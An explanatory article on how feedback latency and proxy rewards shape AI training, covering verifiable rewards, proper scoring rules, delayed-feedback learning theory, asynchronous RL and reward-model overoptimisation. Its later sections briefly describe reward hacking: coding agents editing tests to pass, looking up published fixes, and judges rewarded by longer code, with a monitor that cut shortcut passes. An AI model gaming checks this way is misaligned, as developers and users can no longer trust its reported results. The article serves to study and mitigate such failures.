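# Feedback latency and proxy rewards: which evaluation signals arrive soon enough to train on

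## What is feedback latency, and why do people optimise substitutes?

Feedback latency is the time between an action or judgment and the signal that scores it. It can be seconds for a cook tasting a sauce, or forty years for a forester choosing between two kinds of seedling. Latency matters to anyone who improves by trying something, measuring the result and adjusting, including companies that train AI systems. When the result they care about is slow to arrive, people usually optimise a quicker measurement instead, and a system that gets very good at the quicker measurement may not get any better at achieving that result.

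### One model, three requests

Suppose three people write to the same language model. A programmer wants a function that sorts customer records by date. An economist wants a forecast of next month's inflation figure. An investor wants an argument that the battery recycling industry will be worth more in five years. The model answers each in about a minute.

A test program scores the sorting function almost at once by running it on a few dozen lists and comparing each result with the correct order, which the programmer already knows.

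The forecast can't be scored until the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the Consumer Price Index, the usual measure of American inflation. BLS announces the release dates well ahead, and its *Schedule of Releases for the Consumer Price Index* lists 10 December 2026 for the November figure and 13 January 2027 for the December figure. The economist should specify which figure the forecast refers to, because the wait is 24 days if "next month's figure" means the one published next month and 58 days if it means the one for prices in December.

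Nobody can score the argument about battery recycling before November 2031, and it isn't obvious what measure to use. "Worth more" could refer to share prices, sales or profits, and whoever does the scoring must decide how to treat firms that have merged, failed or moved into another business. The argument is a *market thesis*, a reasoned claim about why an asset, a sector or an economy will change in value over months or years. A market thesis may never receive a clear score.

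In machine learning terms, the model here is a *policy*, a rule that turns a situation into an action or an answer. The *ground truth* is the outcome a person actually cares about, as finally observed. For the economist, that is the published index. For the programmer, it is whether the function correctly sorts every list the business will ever produce. A few dozen test lists only sample that, so the tests are a *proxy*, a measurement that someone uses in place of the ground truth because it is faster or cheaper. The tests are a good proxy, but the investor needs one far more and will probably get it by asking an experienced analyst this week how convincing the argument sounds.

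If the model's developer repeatedly takes such measurements and changes the model in response, the cycle is an *optimisation loop*. The loop is closed when the measurement affects the next action, so displaying a score on a dashboard doesn't close it unless someone acts on the score. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that AI researchers have two names for largely the same tool. They call it an evaluation metric when they use it to monitor a model and a reward model when they use its scores to train one.

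### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model tries outputs and the training process makes the better-rated ones more likely. The rating is the *reward*, the number that the process tries to increase. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a reasoning model, gives the steps in detail. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one; for a programming-contest problem, it ran the code against test cases. The training process then worked out how each attempt had done relative to the other attempts at the same question, a quantity that RL researchers call the advantage:

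$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving out DeepSeek's additional reward for correct formatting), and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much one step can change the model. If all 16 fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. Each step used 32 questions, or 512 attempts, so the run's 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million scored attempts.

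A *verifiable reward* is one that an automatic check computes, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published training recipe, introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its method kept the objective of the older reinforcement learning from human feedback, but replaced the reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer, with a checking function. A few months earlier, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had complained, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, that a reward model scores "what looks good to humans" and not whether the answer solves the problem. In *DéjàQ* (2026), the new reward is 1 or 0, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model.

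Mathematics and code were the first large successes of this method because their checks already existed. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank. A problem with an answer key has nearly all of these properties, and so does a function with thorough tests. In a later passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy says the environment has to be resettable, efficient and rewardable, so that the model can start again, make many attempts and get a score for each.

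The inflation forecast does well on part of this list, because its answer is hardly open to dispute and the economist can look it up for free. But the check takes weeks, and November 2026 has only one outcome to score against, however many forecasts the model writes. The battery-recycling argument does badly on almost all of the list.

A verifiable reward can still be a poor proxy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with such rewards, says that an automatic check makes scoring cheap and reproducible but doesn't ensure that the check matches the goal. It rates the gap between check and goal as low for mathematics answers, low to medium for code, where weak tests let bad programs through, and medium for search questions, where the score depends on how much an answer overlaps with a reference text.

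### Length, delay and cost

The term "long-horizon" can refer to how long a task takes or to how long its outcome takes to arrive. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses it for AI agents that work on their own for long stretches. Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, used it for tasks such as predicting the consequences of vaccines over several decades. A test suite might take a minute to score a program that an agent worked on for a week, whereas the vaccine prediction might take an afternoon to write but could not be scored for decades.

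The time a task takes, the delay before anyone can know its result, and the cost of measuring that result are separate quantities. A task can be high on one and low on the others. The website, essay and diet in the table below are Wei's examples.

| Task | Time to do it | Delay before the result exists | Cost of measuring the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a website like Instagram | Years, for a team | None once it runs | Low: any user can see whether it works |
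| Write an essay full of factual claims | Hours | None | Can exceed the cost of writing it |
| Forecast the November inflation figure | A minute | 24 days | Nothing for the forecaster; BLS does the work |
| Propose a new diet | Seconds | Years | High: a study of many people |
| Argue that an industry will be worth more | A minute | Five years | Unclear until someone defines "worth" |

Even a very large project can be easy to train on if somebody can check the finished work quickly. A judgment made in one second can take ten years to score, which makes it harder to train on, and speeding up the model doesn't shorten that wait.

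Some checks are slow because they take a lot of computation. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes DeepSeek's limited use of large-scale RL on software engineering to long evaluation times, and proposes running evaluations alongside training so that training doesn't have to stop for them. More machines would also help. Other checks are slow because they depend on an event that hasn't happened yet, such as one on 10 December, and spending more can't shorten that wait.

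The effort of checking is easier to reduce than the delay, because one person's work can be reused. Once somebody has solved a contest problem and written down the answer, or written a good set of tests, scoring each new attempt takes almost no effort. This doesn't work for questions about what will happen in 2031, because nobody can prepare the answers in advance.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are the clearest case of a delayed result because the scoring date can be known in advance. A *forecasting question* is a question about a future event, with the date and source that will settle it specified beforehand. An example is "Will US consumer prices in November 2026 be more than 3% above their level a year earlier, according to the BLS release of 10 December?" "Is inflation getting worse?" doesn't qualify because it specifies neither a date nor a source. The *resolution window* is the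 time between the forecast and the date the question settles. If a model answers the consumer price question on 16 November, the window is 24 days.

The forecaster answers with a probability. The usual score is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

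The squaring matters, because it makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*: a score for probabilities whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster believes and *q* the one they report. The score they should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

A forecaster's report $q$ has no effect on $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when they report exactly what they believe, $p$. Someone who believes 70% and reports it expects a score of 0.21; if they exaggerate to 90%, they expect a worse score of 0.25. If the score were instead the plain distance between probability and outcome, the honest 70% would have an expected score of 0.42, and a claim of complete certainty would have a better one of 0.30. A model trained on that score would learn to claim certainty whenever it thought an event more likely than not.

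Luck still affects a forecaster's score under a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance will still get a Brier score of 0.49 three times in ten, when the event doesn't happen, so the score on a single question is weak evidence of skill.

A fixed date doesn't guarantee that the outcome will arrive, either. The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the agency could not collect October's survey prices. It issued no October release and put a dash in its tables. To calculate November's index, it carried September's prices for goods and services forward into October, which the agency says may understate inflation when prices are generally rising. A question about the October 2025 figure could not have been resolved unless it included a fallback.

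### Early signals and late ones

A developer who wants the model to write better market theses could train it now on analysts' ratings. The ratings arrive early, but the model can game them. Training can raise the score through confident prose and familiar-sounding reasoning without making the theses right more often. With further training, the theses may get worse as the ratings climb, which RL researchers call *overoptimisation*. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, describes the same substitution in chat assistants. The effect on a person's life is late and hard to observe, so developers train on things like engagement and helpfulness instead. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) observes part of the problem, which is that people compare answers at the time of the interaction, before anyone has acted on the advice.

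*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) recommends that developers move away from ratings of this kind, in which a person judges an action without seeing its consequences, and take rewards from the environment. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who has eaten the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. That feedback arrives quickly, but the paper also suggests rewarding a language tutor with exam results and a climate-science agent with measured carbon dioxide levels, which both take much longer to arrive.

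A late signal is harder to game in this way, but it can't guide training. DeepSeek's model produced its attempts in rounds of 8,192, and the company trained it for 16 steps on the results of each round, so the 10,400 steps took 650 rounds. If each round had had to wait 24 days for the previous round's scores, as with the inflation forecast, the run would have taken about 43 years. With a five-year wait, it would have taken 3,250 years. A developer could use fewer rounds, but hardly few enough to make training practical for battery recycling.

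Ought described collecting outcome data for such tasks as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". It argued that if developers only know how to train on outcomes, either AI will be of little use for most of the tasks people care about, or very capable systems will optimise flawed measurements of those tasks. It proposed judging the steps of the reasoning instead of the result. Other researchers look for *surrogates*, early measurements from which they can estimate an intervention's effect on a late outcome. Both groups want an early signal that deserves some trust, but someone still has to compare the signal with late outcomes to find out whether it does.

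## How fast must a signal be to steer learning?

A signal is fast enough if the learner can make all the corrections a task needs in the time available. If every score takes L days to arrive, the learner can complete about T/L rounds in T days, using each result in the next round. The inflation forecaster, who waits 24 days, gets about 15 rounds in a year. An investor who waits five years for each result gets six in a thirty-year career.

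Asking more questions at once puts more data into a round but doesn't add rounds. Suppose a program worked before its last 1,024 changes and fails now, and its developers want to know which change broke it. If they test one version at a time and halve the range each time, they need ten rounds. With *n* tests per round, they can split the range into *n* + 1 parts, so in *R* rounds they can distinguish (*n* + 1)^*R* possibilities. They could therefore find the change in two rounds of 31 tests or one round of 1,023. If each test took 24 days, the three searches would take 240, 48 and 24 days.

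Extra tests can replace rounds here because the developers can list every version in advance. RL doesn't allow this, since the policy that produces the second round's attempts doesn't exist until the first round's scores have updated the model. Starting new trials before the old results arrive doesn't help much either. The economist could forecast inflation every day, but each forecast could draw only on feedback about forecasts made at least 24 days earlier.

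### What delay does to regret

Online learning theory studies learners that make one decision after another and get feedback along the way. The usual measure of their performance is *regret*: the reward from the best single option, kept up from start to finish, minus the reward the learner actually got. Over *n* decisions,

$$R_n = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a_t)$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the reward that option $a$ would bring at decision $t$, and $a_t$ is the option the learner took. If 5% of viewers click on one advert and 4% on another, each showing of the worse advert adds 0.01 clicks to the expected regret.

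Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems and multiplies it in adversarial ones. Outcomes in a stochastic problem come from the same distribution throughout, whereas those in an adversarial problem can follow any pattern, so an option that has done well so far may do badly later.

In the stochastic case, results for the same option are interchangeable. A website doesn't care which viewer's click it hears about first, so the only cost of delay is that it shows some bad adverts a few more times before finding out. The expected regret is at most

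$$\mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[G_i^*]$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how far option $i$ falls short of the best one per decision, and $G_i^*$ is the largest number of results for option $i$ that are outstanding at any one time. If the website never has more than 1,000 results outstanding for the worse advert, delay costs it at most 10 clicks, whether the campaign lasts a week or a year.

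For adversarial problems, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm and give each decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a result. With one decision a day and a delay of 24 days, this takes 25 copies, each acting once every 25 days. The regret of an ordinary algorithm over $n$ decisions typically grows like $c\sqrt{n}$, so the total for all the copies is at most $25 \times c\sqrt{n/25} = 5c\sqrt{n}$. The delay multiplies the bound by five, and the extra regret keeps growing as long as the learner keeps making decisions.

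These are upper bounds, and in 2013 matching lower bounds existed only for full-information problems, in which the learner eventually sees what every option would have brought. For a learner that sees only the reward of the option it took, the earlier bound on regret over $T$ decisions was of order $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$, with $K$ options and a delay of $d$. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) showed that the best achievable regret is lower, of order $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$ up to logarithmic factors. With ten options, a delay of 24 therefore less than doubles the regret (√34 against √10). *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) gives one algorithm that does well on both stochastic and adversarial problems when the delay is fixed, so the learner needn't know in advance which kind it faces.

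The comparison with a single best option ignores how today's choice affects tomorrow's situation. The additive result also assumes that the delay is unrelated to the outcome, which is false for many forecasting questions. The question "Will this company go bankrupt before 2030?" settles as soon as the company fails, but stays open until the end of 2029 if it survives. The first scores to arrive therefore all come from bankruptcies, and a forecaster that trained on scores as they came in would learn to overestimate the risk.

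### Scores for a policy that has changed

Training may have replaced a policy by the time its score arrives. For example, a five-year forecast made in November 2021 can't be scored until November 2026, and the language model that made it would predate ChatGPT by a year. The score reflects that model's behavior, which its successors may not share.

AI developers deliberately create a small version of this problem. A training run that waits for the slowest answer leaves machines idle. In *asynchronous* RL, some machines keep writing answers while others update the model, so an update may use answers from a version that is several updates old. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems at lags of 0, 8, 16 and 32 updates. Training was stable without a lag. Reward and accuracy collapsed around step 220 with a lag of 8, step 150 with a lag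 of 16 and step 130 with a lag of 32, and none of these runs recovered.

In the stable run, the direction of each update was nearly unrelated to that of the one before. When the model trained on old attempts, successive updates pointed in similar directions, so the model kept moving the same way and overshot. At a lag of 8, this similarity jumped at around step 180, about 40 steps before the reward fell. Xu and colleagues propose shrinking the part of each update that repeats the previous one, and skipping the update when the two are too similar. They report results close to those of training without a lag.

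The standard correction for old data weights each attempt by how much more likely the current model is to write it than the old model was. Small differences in the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) multiply over a long answer, so the weights can become extreme. If the current model is 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 successive tokens, the weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a run with a lag of ten updates in which a few attempts came to dominate each update and training collapsed, even with weights capped at 8.

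A developer can also make each update smaller. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates between refreshes of the copy that writes the attempts. The largest learning rate that kept training stable was roughly inversely proportional to the interval between refreshes. If the interval doubles, each update has to be about half as large, so the model can move only about as far between refreshes as it did before. How far it can safely move in a given period then depends on the number of refreshes, which is another form of the T/L limit.

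Song and colleagues tested this mainly on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and left out any correction for old data, so better methods may loosen the limit. They also warn that a lower learning rate sometimes only postpones the collapse, so a long stretch of rising reward doesn't prove that a run is stable. A lag can also do harm without causing a collapse. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that admitting older attempts slowed early training.

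In those experiments the attempts were old but an automatic check could score them at once. Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, deals with scores that arrive several updates late because code takes time to run, a large judge model is slow or a person has to review the answer. The method trains immediately on a quick, rough score. When the slow score comes in, it adds a correction to the advantage (the attempt's score relative to the others) in the next update:

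$$\delta = w \, \rho \, (r_{\text{slow}} - r_{\text{fast}})$$

Here $w$ weights the score by its age, and $\rho$, capped at 1, compares how likely the current and old policies are to take the same action.

Raj tried this on a toy problem with three states, two actions and two slow scores that arrived 25 updates late on average. Compared with ignoring the slow scores, waiting for them cut the learned policy's error by a factor of about 27 but took 26 times as long. The late correction cut the error by a factor of about 48 and took no longer than ignoring them. The correction clearly saves time over waiting, but the evidence that it is more accurate is weak, because the 95% intervals for the two factors overlap almost entirely (20 to 99 for waiting, 21 to 151 for the correction). The comparison also fixed $\rho$ at 1, as if the policy had not changed during the wait, so it provides little evidence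 about old attempts like those that wrecked Xu and colleagues' runs. Raj has not yet used the method to train a language model from start to finish.

### Which step earned the result?

An advertiser who changes spending every day but sees only monthly sales can't tell which day's decision worked. In *Seeking Disagreement*, a Stanford course project, Gao, Meng and Blanchet (2026) use this example and a sepsis treatment simulation in which a doctor chooses among eight treatment combinations at each step. Ten steps allow more than a billion sequences, so treating each sequence as a single choice would be impractical. The researchers instead estimate a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the delayed total. In a toy advertising problem, this worked much better than standard methods that learn directly from the total. In a maze with only a success-or-failure result, it helped, but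 the results were noisy.

Researchers disagree about how much a learner loses when it is trained only on the final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models trained on a label for every step of a mathematics solution with reward models trained only on the result. When used to pick the best of 500 solutions, the models trained on step labels did better at every amount of training data. Bad reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer, and checking only the answer misses it.

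Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that such gaps probably come from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the final results. They also fit step rewards to the totals, and prove that the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most of order

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{C/n}$$

leaving out a logarithmic term. $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ the number of recorded attempts. $C$ measures coverage: it is large if the policy often reaches situations, or takes actions in them, that are rare in the records. For the same guarantee, ten times as many steps may require a thousand times as many attempts, which is expensive but far from exponential growth.

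That result requires good coverage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for learners that collect their own data, then constructs a problem in which learning from final scores takes exponentially more attempts than learning from per-step rewards. The problem has only two steps, and its reward depends on $d$ numbers that the learner has to discover. With a reward after each step, the attempts needed grow about as fast as $d^2$. With only the total, they grow at least as fast as $e^{cd}$ for some constant $c$. The credit problem can therefore be severe even over two steps.

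Length does matter when each step partly blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that if a fraction η of the signal survives each step, the trace of step *t* in the result at step *H* shrinks like η^(*H*−*t*). In its example of a 50-stage semiconductor line with η = 0.85, final tests on 10,000 wafers can identify faulty stages only within about 47 stages of the end. Testing ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 stages, because the reach grows with the logarithm of the sample size. An inspection partway along the line would help much more. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues, since $C$ itself grows exponentially with the number of steps in Emadi's setting.

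*VeriGate* (2026) points out that a model that scores each step can be biased and open to gaming, whereas a check on the final answer gives little detail but is hard to game if the checker is sound. Adding up step scores can also reward the wrong thing. If each step of a 100-step proof independently has a 99% chance of being right, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the whole proof is correct only about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

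### How many questions does it take?

Even a prompt score with an obvious cause may be mostly luck. Suppose a developer changes a forecasting model and wants to know whether the new version's Brier score is better by 0.01. Both versions answer the same questions, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The developer wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The true difference then has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the false-alarm rate plus 0.84 for the power. The number of independent questions needed is

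$$n = 2.8^2 \times \left(\frac{0.15}{0.01}\right)^2 = 7.84 \times 225 = 1{,}764$$

If the developer asks 500 next-day questions a day, the asking takes four days and the last answers arrive one day later. If the developer asks 20 ten-year questions a year, the asking takes 88 years and the last answers arrive ten years later.

The developer could ask all 1,764 ten-year questions today and wait only ten years, but they wouldn't be independent. Questions about the same decade share its wars, recessions and elections, so a version that misjudges one of these will lose on many questions at once. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions are worth

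$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.01, no number of questions is worth more than 100 independent ones, and the 1,764 questions are worth about 95. Even with the full 100, the developer would detect a real difference of 0.01 only about one time in ten. The difference would have to be about 0.042 for an 80% chance. Emadi derives the same ceiling of 1/ρ for parallel attempts at a reasoning problem from the same starting point.

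Next-day questions asked on the same day are also correlated, because they depend on the same news. If the 500 questions from one day have a correlation of 0.01 with each other and none with other days' questions, each day provides about as much information as 83 independent questions, and the comparison takes 22 days instead of four. The developer can still finish it because each new day brings new events. The ten-year questions all depend on the same decade, so the developer would have to wait another decade for a second independent batch.

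### Common signals compared

The latencies below are round, illustrative figures, since each kind of signal varies widely. The third column divides a year by the latency to give the most rounds the signal allows per year.

| Signal | Latency | Rounds per year | Noise | Cost of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | 1 minute | 526,000 | Very low, though tests can miss faults | Almost nothing once someone has written the test |
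| Model judge | 10 seconds | 3.2 million | Low to moderate; its biases don't average out | A fraction of a cent to a few cents |
| Human rating | 1 day | 365 | Moderate, because raters disagree | A few dollars, or far more for an expert |
| Next-day forecast | 1 day | 365 | High on one question, but averages out over many days | Low if the source is public |
| Quarterly result | 4 months, with reporting | 3 | High: one figure with many causes | Low, because firms prepare accounts anyway |
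| Clinical outcome | 2 years | 0.5 | High for each patient, so trials need many | Often thousands of dollars per patient |
| Multi-year thesis | 5 years | 0.2 | Very high, with few independent cases | Low for a price, high if experts must judge the outcome |

For unit tests and model judges, these ceilings are far above the 10,400 updates in DeepSeek's run. Generating attempts and updating the model usually take most of the time, so a faster check would save little. A quarterly signal is far too slow for such a run, but it can still help a developer choose between two finished models, which takes only one round if there are enough independent cases.

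## What goes wrong when a fast proxy is optimised?

A fast proxy allows quick corrections, but those corrections also push the model towards behaviour that the proxy wrongly rewards. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It applies to thumbs-up buttons in chat assistants, click counts on websites and tests that score code.

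A proxy score is the true quality plus an error, so selecting the highest scores favours both good work and errors that inflate the score. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error.

### How selection picks up errors

Some errors are random noise. Suppose an analyst rates market theses, and each rating is the thesis's true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of 100 theses will have a rating of about 3.5 on average, half of it quality and half luck. If the investor picks from 10,000 theses, the top rating rises to about 5.4 and the quality behind it to about 2.7. Selecting harder still helps, even though the quality is only half the rating. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this kind of noise can never make the true quality fall as the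 proxy rises. A fall requires noise with more extreme errors or some other kind of mistake.

Other errors appear when the model leaves the range where someone checked the proxy. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may always be better, so a reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces answers far longer than any the reward model was trained on, and the extra length stops improving them. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments. A related error can occur within the checked range. If well-informed people write longer and better answers, length predicts quality, but adding words to an answer doesn't improve it.

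A model can also game the measurement. A coding agent might edit the tests so that they pass, or find the published solution online. The model need not intend to cheat, because if attempts that tamper with the tests score well, RL makes tampering more likely. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of them.

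### The overoptimisation curves

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation before 2022 but had rarely measured it carefully, because the ground truth in chat training is what people prefer, and collecting enough human comparisons is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold standard" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices and serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers were really improving.

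They optimised in two ways. One was RL. The other was *best-of-n selection*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far either method had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the *KL divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the optimised one. For each answer $y$, the fraction is how many times more likely $\pi$ is to write it than $\pi_0$ is, and the formula averages the logarithm of this fraction over answers written by $\pi$. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. It behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d$. For best-of-n selection the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and 2.4 for the best of 1,000.

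The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the gain in gold score and $\beta$ governs the loss. At first the gold score rises with the proxy score. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n selection and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for RL, then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\beta$ to answers outside the range where the proxy was checked. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its prediction up to *n* = 60,000, and report that the formulas predict accurately.

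Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could move further before its answers got worse. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had only the same effect as stopping the run earlier, though the researchers suspected this result depended on their settings.

The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the answers people choose and the ones that would serve them best, which would add to the damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in *direct alignment algorithms*, which train on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. The RL curve also fitted the results for these algorithms well, with GPT-4's preferences as the ground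 truth. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only error the models were exploiting.

### What a late reading costs

The peak is visible only in ground-truth measurements, so if they arrive late, training continues past it. The following calculation is an illustration based on the best-of-n curve, not a result from Gao and colleagues.

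Suppose $d$ grows by $v$ a day and each reading of the ground truth arrives $L$ days late. The developer stops as soon as the readings show that the peak has passed. By then $d$ has gone $vL$ beyond the peak, and the true reward is

$$R\left(\frac{\alpha}{2\beta} + vL\right) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta} - \beta (vL)^2$$

The loss is therefore $\beta(vL)^2$, so doubling the delay quadruples the loss. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $v = 0.1$, the reward peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$.

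| Delay in reading the ground truth | Overshoot in *d* | Loss | True reward when training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 |
| 7 days | 0.7 | 0.1225 | 0.8775 |
| 14 days | 1.4 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 20 days | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 24 days | 2.4 | 1.44 | −0.44 |

The developer loses almost nothing with a one-day delay, but with the inflation forecaster's 24-day delay, the model ends up worse than it was before training, even though its proxy score rises throughout.

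The calculation assumes that the readings have no noise, the proxy never changes and $d$ grows at a constant speed. A constant speed is realistic for RL. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which makes $d$ roughly proportional to the steps. It isn't realistic for best-of-n selection, because moving from $d = 2$ to $d = 3.4$ requires going from the best of about 150 answers to the best of about 285,000. For a small overshoot on the RL curve, the loss is about $\beta(vL)^2/2d^*$, where $d^*$ is the position of the peak, so it also grows with the square of the delay. A developer who has saved earlier versions can return to the best one and lose only the time and computing spent since, unless people were already using the later versions.

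Because the loss depends on $vL$, a developer who can't shorten the delay can reduce the loss by training more slowly. The developer can also refresh the proxy with new ground truth during training. If training covers the same distance in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of $\beta d \log k$ over using one proxy throughout. Delay limits the number of refreshes, so over a year the predicted gain with daily outcomes (365 refreshes) is about 2.2 times the gain with a 24-day wait (about 15). Gao and colleagues derived the formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages are very short. Refreshing also does not reduce the loss from plain noise.

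### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors in a proxy have almost no effect on training and that others speed it up. If a proxy gives a bad answer a wrong score that is still below the model's current average, training generally won't make that answer more likely. Errors on answers that the model almost never gives also have little effect over a limited amount of training.

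Some errors in a proxy reward can help training. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, training pushes an answer up in proportion to its current probability multiplied by its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose a model gives the best answer 0.1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and that their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is about −0.64, so both the best and the mediocre answers are above average. The mediocre one gets a push about 176 times as strong because the model gives it much more often. The model then settles on the mediocre answer and may take a very long time to leave it. A proxy that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would get the model to the best answer sooner than the true reward would.

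The proofs cover a simplified model with one question, a fixed list of answers and exact updates, but an experiment with a real language model gave a similar result. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model, giving half the reward for following a single instruction could lead it to learn only the easy one, whereas giving a reward only for following both let it learn both. In other cases the half reward worked, sometimes even when the all-or-nothing reward failed.

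A developer therefore can't judge a proxy just by counting its errors. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and checked whether the more accurate reward models produced better language models. Even when they excluded errors that their theory classed as harmless, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

### Tests as a proxy for useful software

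Weak tests let broken programs through, but tests can also fail programs that work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may fail other valid solutions. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes reward models that score an agent's work without running tests, which saves time but replaces the tests with a learned proxy.

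The Qwen Team (2026), which builds Alibaba's language models, compares coding rewards on three qualities in *The Verification Horizon*. *Scalability* is whether a developer can produce the score cheaply enough for training, *faithfulness* is how much of the user's intention it reflects, and *robustness* is whether it stays accurate on unusual work and under pressure from a stronger model. The team argues that most methods achieve only two. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Model judges are scalable and faithful but easier to exploit. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them. The team tried four kinds of reward.

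| Reward | Task | Problem the team found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, plus a monitor of the agent's actions | Fix bugs in existing projects | Agents looked up the published fix | Passes obtained through shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56% |
| A judge that operates the page in a browser | Build web pages | Judges that saw only code and screenshots rewarded longer code | Score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
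| Users' replies to the agent | Engineers' daily work | Only 3.5% of replies were positive; 76.6% were neutral | 28.1% on an internal benchmark, against 14.8% for ordinary training on the conversations |
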